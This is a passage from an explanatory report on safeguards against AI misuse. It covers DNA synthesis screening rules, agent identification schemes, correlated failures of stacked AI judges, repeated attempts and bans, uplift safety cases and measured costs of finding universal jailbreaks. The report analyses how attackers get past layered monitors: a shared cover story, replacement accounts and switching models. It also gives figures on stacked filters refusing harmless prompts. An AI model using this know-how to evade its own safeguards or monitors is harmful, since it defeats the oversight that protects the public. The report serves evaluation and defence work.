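Some goods are dangerous enough that the supplier ought to examine every order. The most developed example is synthetic DNA, which laboratories buy from companies that make it to a specified sequence. AI may help someone with the knowledge needed to misuse biology, but they would still have to obtain the material. The Decoder's *AI can now coach amateur virologists* reports that in June 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind were among those who urged Congress to make screening compulsory.

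The DNA supplier does the screening, a process Gammack describes from inside the industry in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*. The company compares the ordered sequence with those of known pathogens, toxins and other hazards. If it finds a worrying match, it investigates the customer, their institution and the intended use before deciding whether to make the DNA.

Much of the evidence for the sequence check is in the order itself, because a buyer can't receive a dangerous sequence without ordering it. Banks and messaging platforms lack this advantage, since a scam message, for example, can look exactly like an honest one. It makes no difference to the sequence check whether a person or an agent fills in the form. The check on the customer is more vulnerable to agents, because a model that can invent a medical history can presumably invent a research project. The supplier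 should therefore confirm the details with the institution directly.

Many suppliers belong to the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group with a common screening protocol, but membership is voluntary. Gammack calls the arrangement largely an honor system. Screening costs money, delays some orders and sometimes means turning business away. A competitor that skips it may win the sale. According to the advocacy group ARI (2026), several US companies shipped hazardous material to testers without making basic enquiries.

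On November 5, 2026, the White House issued a national DNA screening policy that replaces a 2024 framework. According to NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, anyone who receives federal money for life sciences must buy synthetic DNA and RNA, and the benchtop machines that make them, from certified suppliers. A certified supplier must use screening software that NIST has verified, check who its customers are, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. NIST will also test suppliers by posing as an adversary, so certification no longer relies on a company's own assurances. A researcher who violates the policy can lose their funding and up to five years of eligibility, and the violation can count against the whole institution.

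Benchtop machines are harder to safeguard because they move supply into the customer's laboratory. Any safeguard there runs on hardware that the user owns and may be able to tamper with, whereas Anderson requires a monitor to be tamper-proof. The policy requires the machine to refuse any job that a verified screener has not authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use. This keeps the decision outside the laboratory, provided nobody can alter the machine to ignore it.

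The federal policy takes full effect only in October 2027, and it does not cover private buyers. A company that sells to both covered and private buyers may decide to screen everyone, but one with only private customers has little reason to start. The policy therefore leaves out the buyer in Case C, a private individual with a self-run agent. Scientists outside the government welcomed the change from voluntary to verified screening but worried about its narrow scope and about whether NIST would get the money to do the work, according to the Chinese news report *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026).

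A California law enacted on September 30, summarised in CalMatters' *AB 1864* (2026), goes further in one respect because it applies to anyone who makes or sells the covered DNA or machines in the state, whoever pays. Sellers must follow the federal framework and publicly state that they do, or face a penalty of up to $5,000 a day. However, the law refers to the 2024 framework, which the federal government has since replaced, and it relies on the seller's own statement rather than the tests required by the new policy.

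A Senate bill, S. 3741, would have the Secretary of Commerce require all gene synthesis providers to screen orders and customers, according to National Law Review's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework* (2026). NTI wants lawmakers to merge it with a House bill and pass the result early in the next Congress. NTI also wants NIST to test screening software against AI-designed sequences, which may resemble existing database entries less closely.

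American law would still not reach most of the world's suppliers. About 34% of suppliers are in China, according to ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk*, which argues that the two governments should include screening in their talks. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, points to parallel efforts in the UK, the EU and New Zealand. She also suggests that foreign suppliers may adopt screening without a treaty, to keep their access to American customers.

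The biosecurity funder Sentinel Bio wants more than 80% of suppliers to screen both orders and customers by 2030, and 90% to recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026, *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*). It also wants published information to leave a bad actor unsure which suppliers might let an order through. Meeting the first target would be a great improvement on an honor system, but it could still leave almost one supplier in five without full screening, and a determined buyer needs only one. By contrast, when a bank blocks a payment from an account it holds, no other bank can make that payment instead.

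### Agents that identify themselves

Since counterparties struggle to detect agents, several companies have proposed that agents identify themselves. Under Web Bot Auth, a proposed standard for websites, an agent signs each web request with its operator's secret cryptographic key, and the site uses the matching key, which the operator has published, to confirm which operator the request came from. Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, announced in October 2025, applies the same idea to shopping, so merchants can tell recognised agents from other automated traffic. The AP2 mandates and Mastercard's agent tokens likewise tie a payment to a particular agent.

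A valid signature identifies an operator the site can hold responsible. The site can set separate limits for each operator, send complaints to the right company and stop accepting a key after abuse. If a hosted shopping agent makes fraudulent orders, its operator can find the customer who gave the instruction. But the signature does not show the customer's purpose, so a malicious user's requests through a reputable agent will also carry a valid signature.

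These schemes mainly bind honest agents because people who run their own agents can choose whether to take part. An unsigned agent looks like any other visitor to a site, and on a phone app it looks much like a person. The site could ban unsigned agents, but it would have to detect them to enforce the ban, and the schemes were created because detection is difficult.

Identification is more effective when the business can refuse everyone who lacks it. A shop might sell a sensitive product only to a verified person or to an agent whose operator accepts liability. The user in Case C could then no longer leave out the signature and be treated as an ordinary customer. The rule would also require every human buyer to prove who they are.

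The schemes may discourage the honesty they depend on. If sites use signatures mainly to block agents or charge them more, operators will have good reason to stop signing. Sites that want agents to identify themselves should probably treat signed agents at least as well as unsigned visitors.

### Exclusion, surveillance and friction

Counterparty checks apply to all of a service's users, nearly all of whom are honest. Strict identity verification shuts out people without suitable documents or a bank account. Scientists without an institution to vouch for them may find it harder to buy DNA, even for harmless work. Detectors of automated use may mistake a disabled person's assistive software for an agent. A phone agent could also be the most convenient way for that person to use an app.

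Like a developer's monitors, many of these checks depend on stored records. Eight years of DNA orders could reveal a company's research plans. The risk is greater on a messaging platform, because a system that can trace scammers can trace anyone. The regulations behind the phone study prohibit politically sensitive speech as well as fraud, so a platform that enforced all of them well would protect people from scams but also make dissent more dangerous.

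These checks also hinder legitimate agents. A railway's site may reject all automation, including an agent booking a train for a customer, while a scammer's phone agent continues unnoticed. If sites respond by accepting only agents from a few well-known companies, people who run open models for privacy or to save money will lose access along with the criminals. New operators would have to seek approval from the sites or payment networks that keep the lists of accepted agents, some of which may offer competing agents.

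These burdens are easier to justify when a check is narrow and the possible harm is severe. DNA suppliers can compare sequences automatically and investigate only the few orders that raise concern, and Monrad and colleagues make cheap, easy access for legitimate customers one of their four conditions for success. Demanding identification for every message or ordinary purchase would burden far more people to prevent harms that are mostly smaller. Limits on new accounts and delays on first payments to strangers would probably prevent many of the same harms while collecting less information about everyone else.

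## How safeguards work in combination

No safeguard described so far stops every harmful action, so developers and operators use several at once, which engineers call defence in depth. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) describes the best-known illustration of this, the Swiss cheese model, in which each safeguard is a slice with holes and harm gets through only where the holes line up. This happens more often when the safeguards fail on the same cases.

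### When two layers miss the same cases

Suppose that each of two layers stops 90% of harmful actions. If their misses are independent, the second layer stops 90% of what the first lets through, and only 1% gets past both. If they miss exactly the same actions, the second layer adds nothing and 10% gets through. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the formula for everything in between:

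*P* = *p*<sub>1</sub>*p*<sub>2</sub> + ρ√(*p*<sub>1</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>1</sub>)*p*<sub>2</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>2</sub>)).

Here *P* is the share that both layers miss, *p*<sub>1</sub> and *p*<sub>2</sub> are their separate miss rates, and ρ is the correlation between their misses. With both miss rates at 10%, the results are:

| Correlation (ρ) | Harmful actions that get past both |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1% |
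| 0.25 | 3.3% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% |
| 0.75 | 7.8% |
| 1 | 10% |

Layers that rely on the same evidence tend to fail together. Suppose two AI judges both give weight to the user's stated purpose. Of 1,000 harmful requests, 80 come with a convincing claim that the user is an authorised security tester, and both judges approve them. Each judge also misses 20 of the other 920 requests at random, so each misses 100, or 10%. About 80 requests get past both judges, compared with about 10 if their misses were independent.

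Even that figure holds only if malicious users don't learn which story works. Once they do, they will all tell it, and both judges will miss nearly all of their requests. A layer that doesn't depend on the story, such as a list of addresses the agent may contact, could still stop most of them.

*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) recounts how Knight and Leveson found that programs written independently by different people failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent, because people with similar training make similar mistakes in the same hard places. These shared failures limit the reliability that software engineers had hoped to get from such programs. AI models have the same problem. When Nogueira and colleagues combined programs from five models by majority vote, reliability improved less than half as much as it would have if the models'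 errors had been independent.

For checks on agents' actions, Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, compared AgentTrust's fixed rules with four AI judges on 560 actions that a safeguard should block:

| Pair | Missed by each alone | Expected joint misses if independent | Actual joint misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two AI judges | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% |
| Fixed rules and an AI judge | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |

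The rules were less accurate than the judge, but adding them to the judge helped more than adding a second judge. Using judges from different companies helped little. Improving one layer can also fail to improve the combination. An extra set of rules for cloud systems cut the rule layer's miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1% (counting referrals to a person as misses), but it caught nothing that a panel of three judges had let through.

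These results do not establish that rules and judges fail independently, and Yang's formal test for independence was inconclusive. Nobody in the experiment adapted their actions to get past the checks. The rules missed 52.9% of harmful actions on unfamiliar material, and on another team's collection of risky scripts, the rules and judges missed many of the same ones.

The results also depend on who handles doubtful cases. One judge referred 47 of the 560 actions to a person. It missed 1.4% of the actions if those referrals count as catches, and 9.8% if they count as misses. The 9.8% figure is the right one when the person who receives the referral is the malicious user.

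A transfer limit is useful alongside any detector because it does not need to fail independently of the detector to limit losses. Suppose the supplier list and the second approver in Case A together miss a sham supplier 5% of the time, and the $3,000 first-month limit applies. The expected first-month loss is then at most $150 per sham supplier. If both checks rely on the same false record and always miss the sham supplier, the loss is still at most $3,000.

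Multiplying safeguards' separate test results can give a misleading estimate of their combined strength, even when the correlation between their failures is known, because one layer may change what the next one receives. Alotaibi and Ahmed stacked safeguards around Vicuna-7B, a small chat model from 2023, and attacked the assembled system. With six layers, 57% of attacks succeeded, compared with the 47% predicted from separate tests. The strongest of the six had let 65% through on its own. Most of the full stack's protection came from a seventh layer, a separate model that screens prompts and answers. Adding it cut the success rate to 2%, but on its own it had let through only 3% of attacks, and 19% under a different attack method.

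### Repeated attempts and bans

A malicious user who fails once can try again, and an agent makes this easy. *Helpful to a Fault* (2026) argues that a single success rate ignores the effort an attack takes, and measures agent misuse by the time to the first success.

If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. A safeguard that stops each attempt with 95% probability therefore has a 64% chance of letting through at least one of 20 attempts.

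Bans change the calculation. Suppose that each failed attempt leads to a ban with probability *b*. An attempt can then succeed, with probability *p*, or fail and end in a ban, with probability (1 − *p*)*b*. Otherwise the user tries again in the same position as before. The chance of succeeding before a ban is therefore

*p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)*b*).

For *p* = 5% and *b* = 20%, this is 0.05 / 0.24, or about 21%. It assumes that a ban is final. A user who can open another account gets another 21% chance:

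| Chance of a ban after each failure | Success with one account | With three accounts | With ten accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 51% | 88% | 99.9% |
| 20% | 21% | 50% | 90% |
| 50% | 10% | 26% | 63% |
| 100% | 5% | 14% | 40% |

A user who can always return will eventually succeed, so bans only delay them. If each attempt has a 5% chance of success (*p* = 5%), the user fails 19 times on average before the first success. With a 20% chance of a ban after each failure, they are banned about 3.8 times. If identity checks make each new account take two days to obtain, the bans add about a week. Someone with a stock of stolen or fraudulent accounts loses almost no time.

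The other assumptions can be wrong in either direction. Users learn from refusals, so *p* may rise with each attempt, and a jailbreak that works once may work again immediately. But the developer may fix the weakness, and some requests may never succeed however often the user tries.

Bans work better against projects that need several separate successes. If an account has a 21% chance of completing each step before it is banned, and nothing carries over between steps, its chance of completing three steps is 0.21<sup>3</sup>, or about 0.9%. A reusable jailbreak removes most of that advantage.

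Repeated requests also put honest users at risk of a ban. If a classifier wrongly blocks 0.05% of harmless requests and each block has a 20% chance of leading to a ban, an honest user has a 63% chance of being banned within 10,000 requests. A busy coding agent could make that many requests in about 33 tasks of 300 rounds each.

### The UK principles

Evaluators need a way to judge all these layers together. AISI's *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, which the UK institute published in February 2025, sets out five steps for a developer:

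1. State what the safeguards must prevent, which malicious users they must stop, and what the developer is assuming.
2. List the safeguards. *System safeguards*, such as classifiers, stop someone who has access from getting harmful behaviour. *Access safeguards*, such as identity checks, keep malicious users out. *Maintenance safeguards* keep the other two kinds effective.
3. Gather evidence, for example by paying red-teamers to attack single layers or the whole system.
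4. Plan regular reassessments, because new jailbreaks appear after release.
5. Decide whether the evidence and the plan are sufficient, preferably with outside reviewers.

This is a good checklist, but it doesn't establish how much protection is enough. A developer could follow every step and still not know whether, say, resisting an expert for seven hours is adequate. AISI's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* describes what is missing as a measure of effectiveness with a threshold for each level of risk.

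### From effort to risk

Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, propose such a measure. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Theirs concerns a hypothetical developer and a "novice", someone with little relevant experience and less than $30,000. It has five steps:

1. **Measure the effort.** Experts write a representative set of harmful requests. Red-teamers try to get them answered, and the developer records how many they complete as their hours add up.
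2. **Add the cost of bans.** Red-teamers keep their accounts, but the developer adds time to their score whenever the system would have banned them. A second team measures how long it takes to get past the identity checks and return.
3. **Estimate the risk without the assistant.** Experts estimate how many people attempt the harm each year, how long they persist, how likely they are to succeed after a given time, and how much damage a success does.
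4. **Estimate the risk with the assistant.** The developer first estimates how much faster an unguarded assistant would make the work, and then adds the time needed to evade the safeguards.
5. **Compare and respond.** The difference between the two risks is the assistant's "uplift". The developer keeps testing after release, and improves the safeguards or restricts access before the risk crosses a set threshold.

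In symbols, the yearly risk is

*R* = *aD* ∫ *p*(*t*) *f*(*t*) d*t*,

where *a* is the number of attempts, *D* is the damage per success, *p*(*t*) is the chance of success after time *t*, and *f*(*t*) describes how long people are willing to spend. Safeguards lower *p*(*t*) because part of the time goes on evading them.

As an invented example, suppose that 20 people a year attempt a harm that would cost $10 million. Half give up after ten weeks and half after 30. Each week of work adds 0.2 percentage points to the chance of success without the assistant, and one point with an assistant that has no safeguards. If safeguards force a user to spend three weeks evading them for every week of useful work, each calendar week adds only 0.25 points.

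| Situation | Average chance of success | Expected yearly damage | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 4% | $8 million | None |
| Unguarded assistant | 20% | $40 million | $32 million |
| Assistant with safeguards | 5% | $10 million | $2 million |

The safeguards do not stop anyone in this example. They reduce the uplift by 94% because most users run out of patience first.

### Where the model is weakest

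Clymer and colleagues list six assumptions behind the uplift model and acknowledge that some are false, though they believe a developer can make each one conservative. The assumption that the number of attempts stays fixed may be the hardest to defend. An agent that makes a crime easier could tempt more people to try it, as the die-roll experiments by Köbis and colleagues suggest. If the number of attempts in the example doubled to 40, the expected damage with the same safeguards would be $20 million, and the uplift would be $12 million, six times the original estimate.

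The model also assumes that users make the same requests however long evasion takes. If every useful week required nine weeks of evasion, the formula would give an expected damage of $4 million, less than with no assistant. In reality, people would work without the assistant or switch to another one.

The third difficulty is that some harms can happen before the developer has time to respond. The safety case covers harms that would take a novice at least two weeks to cause, and it allows the developer a month to respond to a new weakness. In a simulation with example settings, risk crossed the threshold three months after a universal jailbreak appeared, so a month was quick enough. But the cloud break-in that Anthropic investigated took about three hours, and a fraudulent payment can take a single request. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that their argument is hard to make for harms that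 need few requests, and they leave fast harms as an open problem.

The attackers in Case B may not be novices either. A state-sponsored team has more money and skill than the model assumes, and it may use stolen accounts, which a law-abiding red team can't. Experts can adjust for illegal methods, but the estimate then depends on their judgement. The framework is most convincing for slow, complex projects by amateurs, such as an attempt to make a biological weapon.

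### Measurements in 2026

Recent work has applied parts of this approach. Under Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework v2*, the company may release a model that could substantially contribute to a catastrophe only after putting safeguards in place and validating them. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) measured in dollars the effort an attack requires. In July 2026, their team at the research organisation FAR.AI tested four leading models with 1,000 random combinations of known jailbreak techniques, using requests about cyberattacks and chemical, biological, nuclear and explosive weapons.

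Finding a universal jailbreak cost about $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The team found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. They estimated with 95% confidence that finding one, if it exists among attacks of this kind, would cost at least $14,200 in any one subject area.

These prices are better for comparing models than for predicting what a criminal would pay. They are calculated for an attacker who has FAR.AI's tools, and they exclude the cost of replacing banned accounts. The tests also left out methods that adapt to the target's answers, which may find weaknesses that fixed methods miss. Timm and colleagues describe their standard as a minimum and note that a full safety case requires much deeper risk modelling.

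The effort needed to defeat safeguards also varies by subject. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, experts needed ten minutes to defeat one model's safeguards against biological misuse, and more than seven hours for another model released six months later. This is real progress, but it doesn't extend to every subject. *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on FAR.AI's website, describes a single model whose safeguards took about five hours to defeat for biological requests and about ten minutes for other harmful ones. An estimate based on biological requests would therefore greatly overstate the effort needed for fraud.

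### What extra layers cost

The way a system combines its layers determines which mistakes it makes. Suppose that two independent layers each miss 10% of harmful actions and wrongly block 1% of harmless ones:

| Rule for combining them | Harmful actions missed | Harmless actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Block if either layer objects | 1% | About 2% |
| Block only if both object | 19% | 0.01% |

Most stacks use the first rule, so every new layer can add false positives. Correlated layers add fewer, because they often block the same harmless actions, but interactions between layers can cancel this benefit. In the experiment by Alotaibi and Ahmed, the model left 8% of harmless prompts unanswered with no safeguards, and between 8% and 39% with one. With all seven, it left 83% unanswered, including 23 of the 100 prompts that it had answered with each layer alone. The researchers chose prompts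 that resemble harmful ones, and the model was old and small, so ordinary users of current systems would see far fewer refusals. The result is still a good reason to test harmless work on the complete stack.

Safeguard layers also slow the agent down. If an AI judge needs two seconds for each tool call, a task with 300 calls takes ten minutes longer. Layers that run in parallel delay the task only as long as the slowest one takes, but a human approver can delay it for hours.

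### Users who move to another model

Timm and colleagues warn that malicious users blocked by one model can "shop around" for another. By their figures, if Grok 4.5 is good enough for a particular crime, the attacker faces a cost of about $58, however well Anthropic protects Fable 5. Strong safeguards on one model therefore mainly protect against harms that need that model's extra ability.

That advantage is temporary, because open-weight models are only months behind and the gap is shrinking. On cyber tasks, AISI measured the gap at four to seven months in 2026, down from six to ten months for most of 2025.

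Suppose a developer's safeguards block 100 malicious users, 60 of them switch to another model, and each is half as likely to succeed there. The harm falls by 70%, although the developer would record all 100 as stopped. To measure the benefit, an evaluator has to know what the blocked users did next, which the developer usually can't see.

Anthropic's draft scale for rating cyber jailbreaks accounts for such alternatives by scoring how much a jailbreak lets an attacker do beyond what available tools already allow. One of its examples is Log4Shell, a serious software flaw disclosed in December 2021. A jailbreak that let a model discover the flaw before it became public would have received a high rating. The same jailbreak would now receive the lowest rating, because every scanner detects the flaw.

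Safeguards also drive away honest users. A penetration tester whom a classifier keeps interrupting may switch to an open model, which takes legitimate work away from the services with the best monitoring. Still, even a temporary obstacle to malicious users can be valuable. AISI calls the time between the discovery of a dangerous capability and its wide availability an "adaptation buffer". A few months may be enough to repair software or prepare a bank's fraud checks, if someone uses the time to do it.
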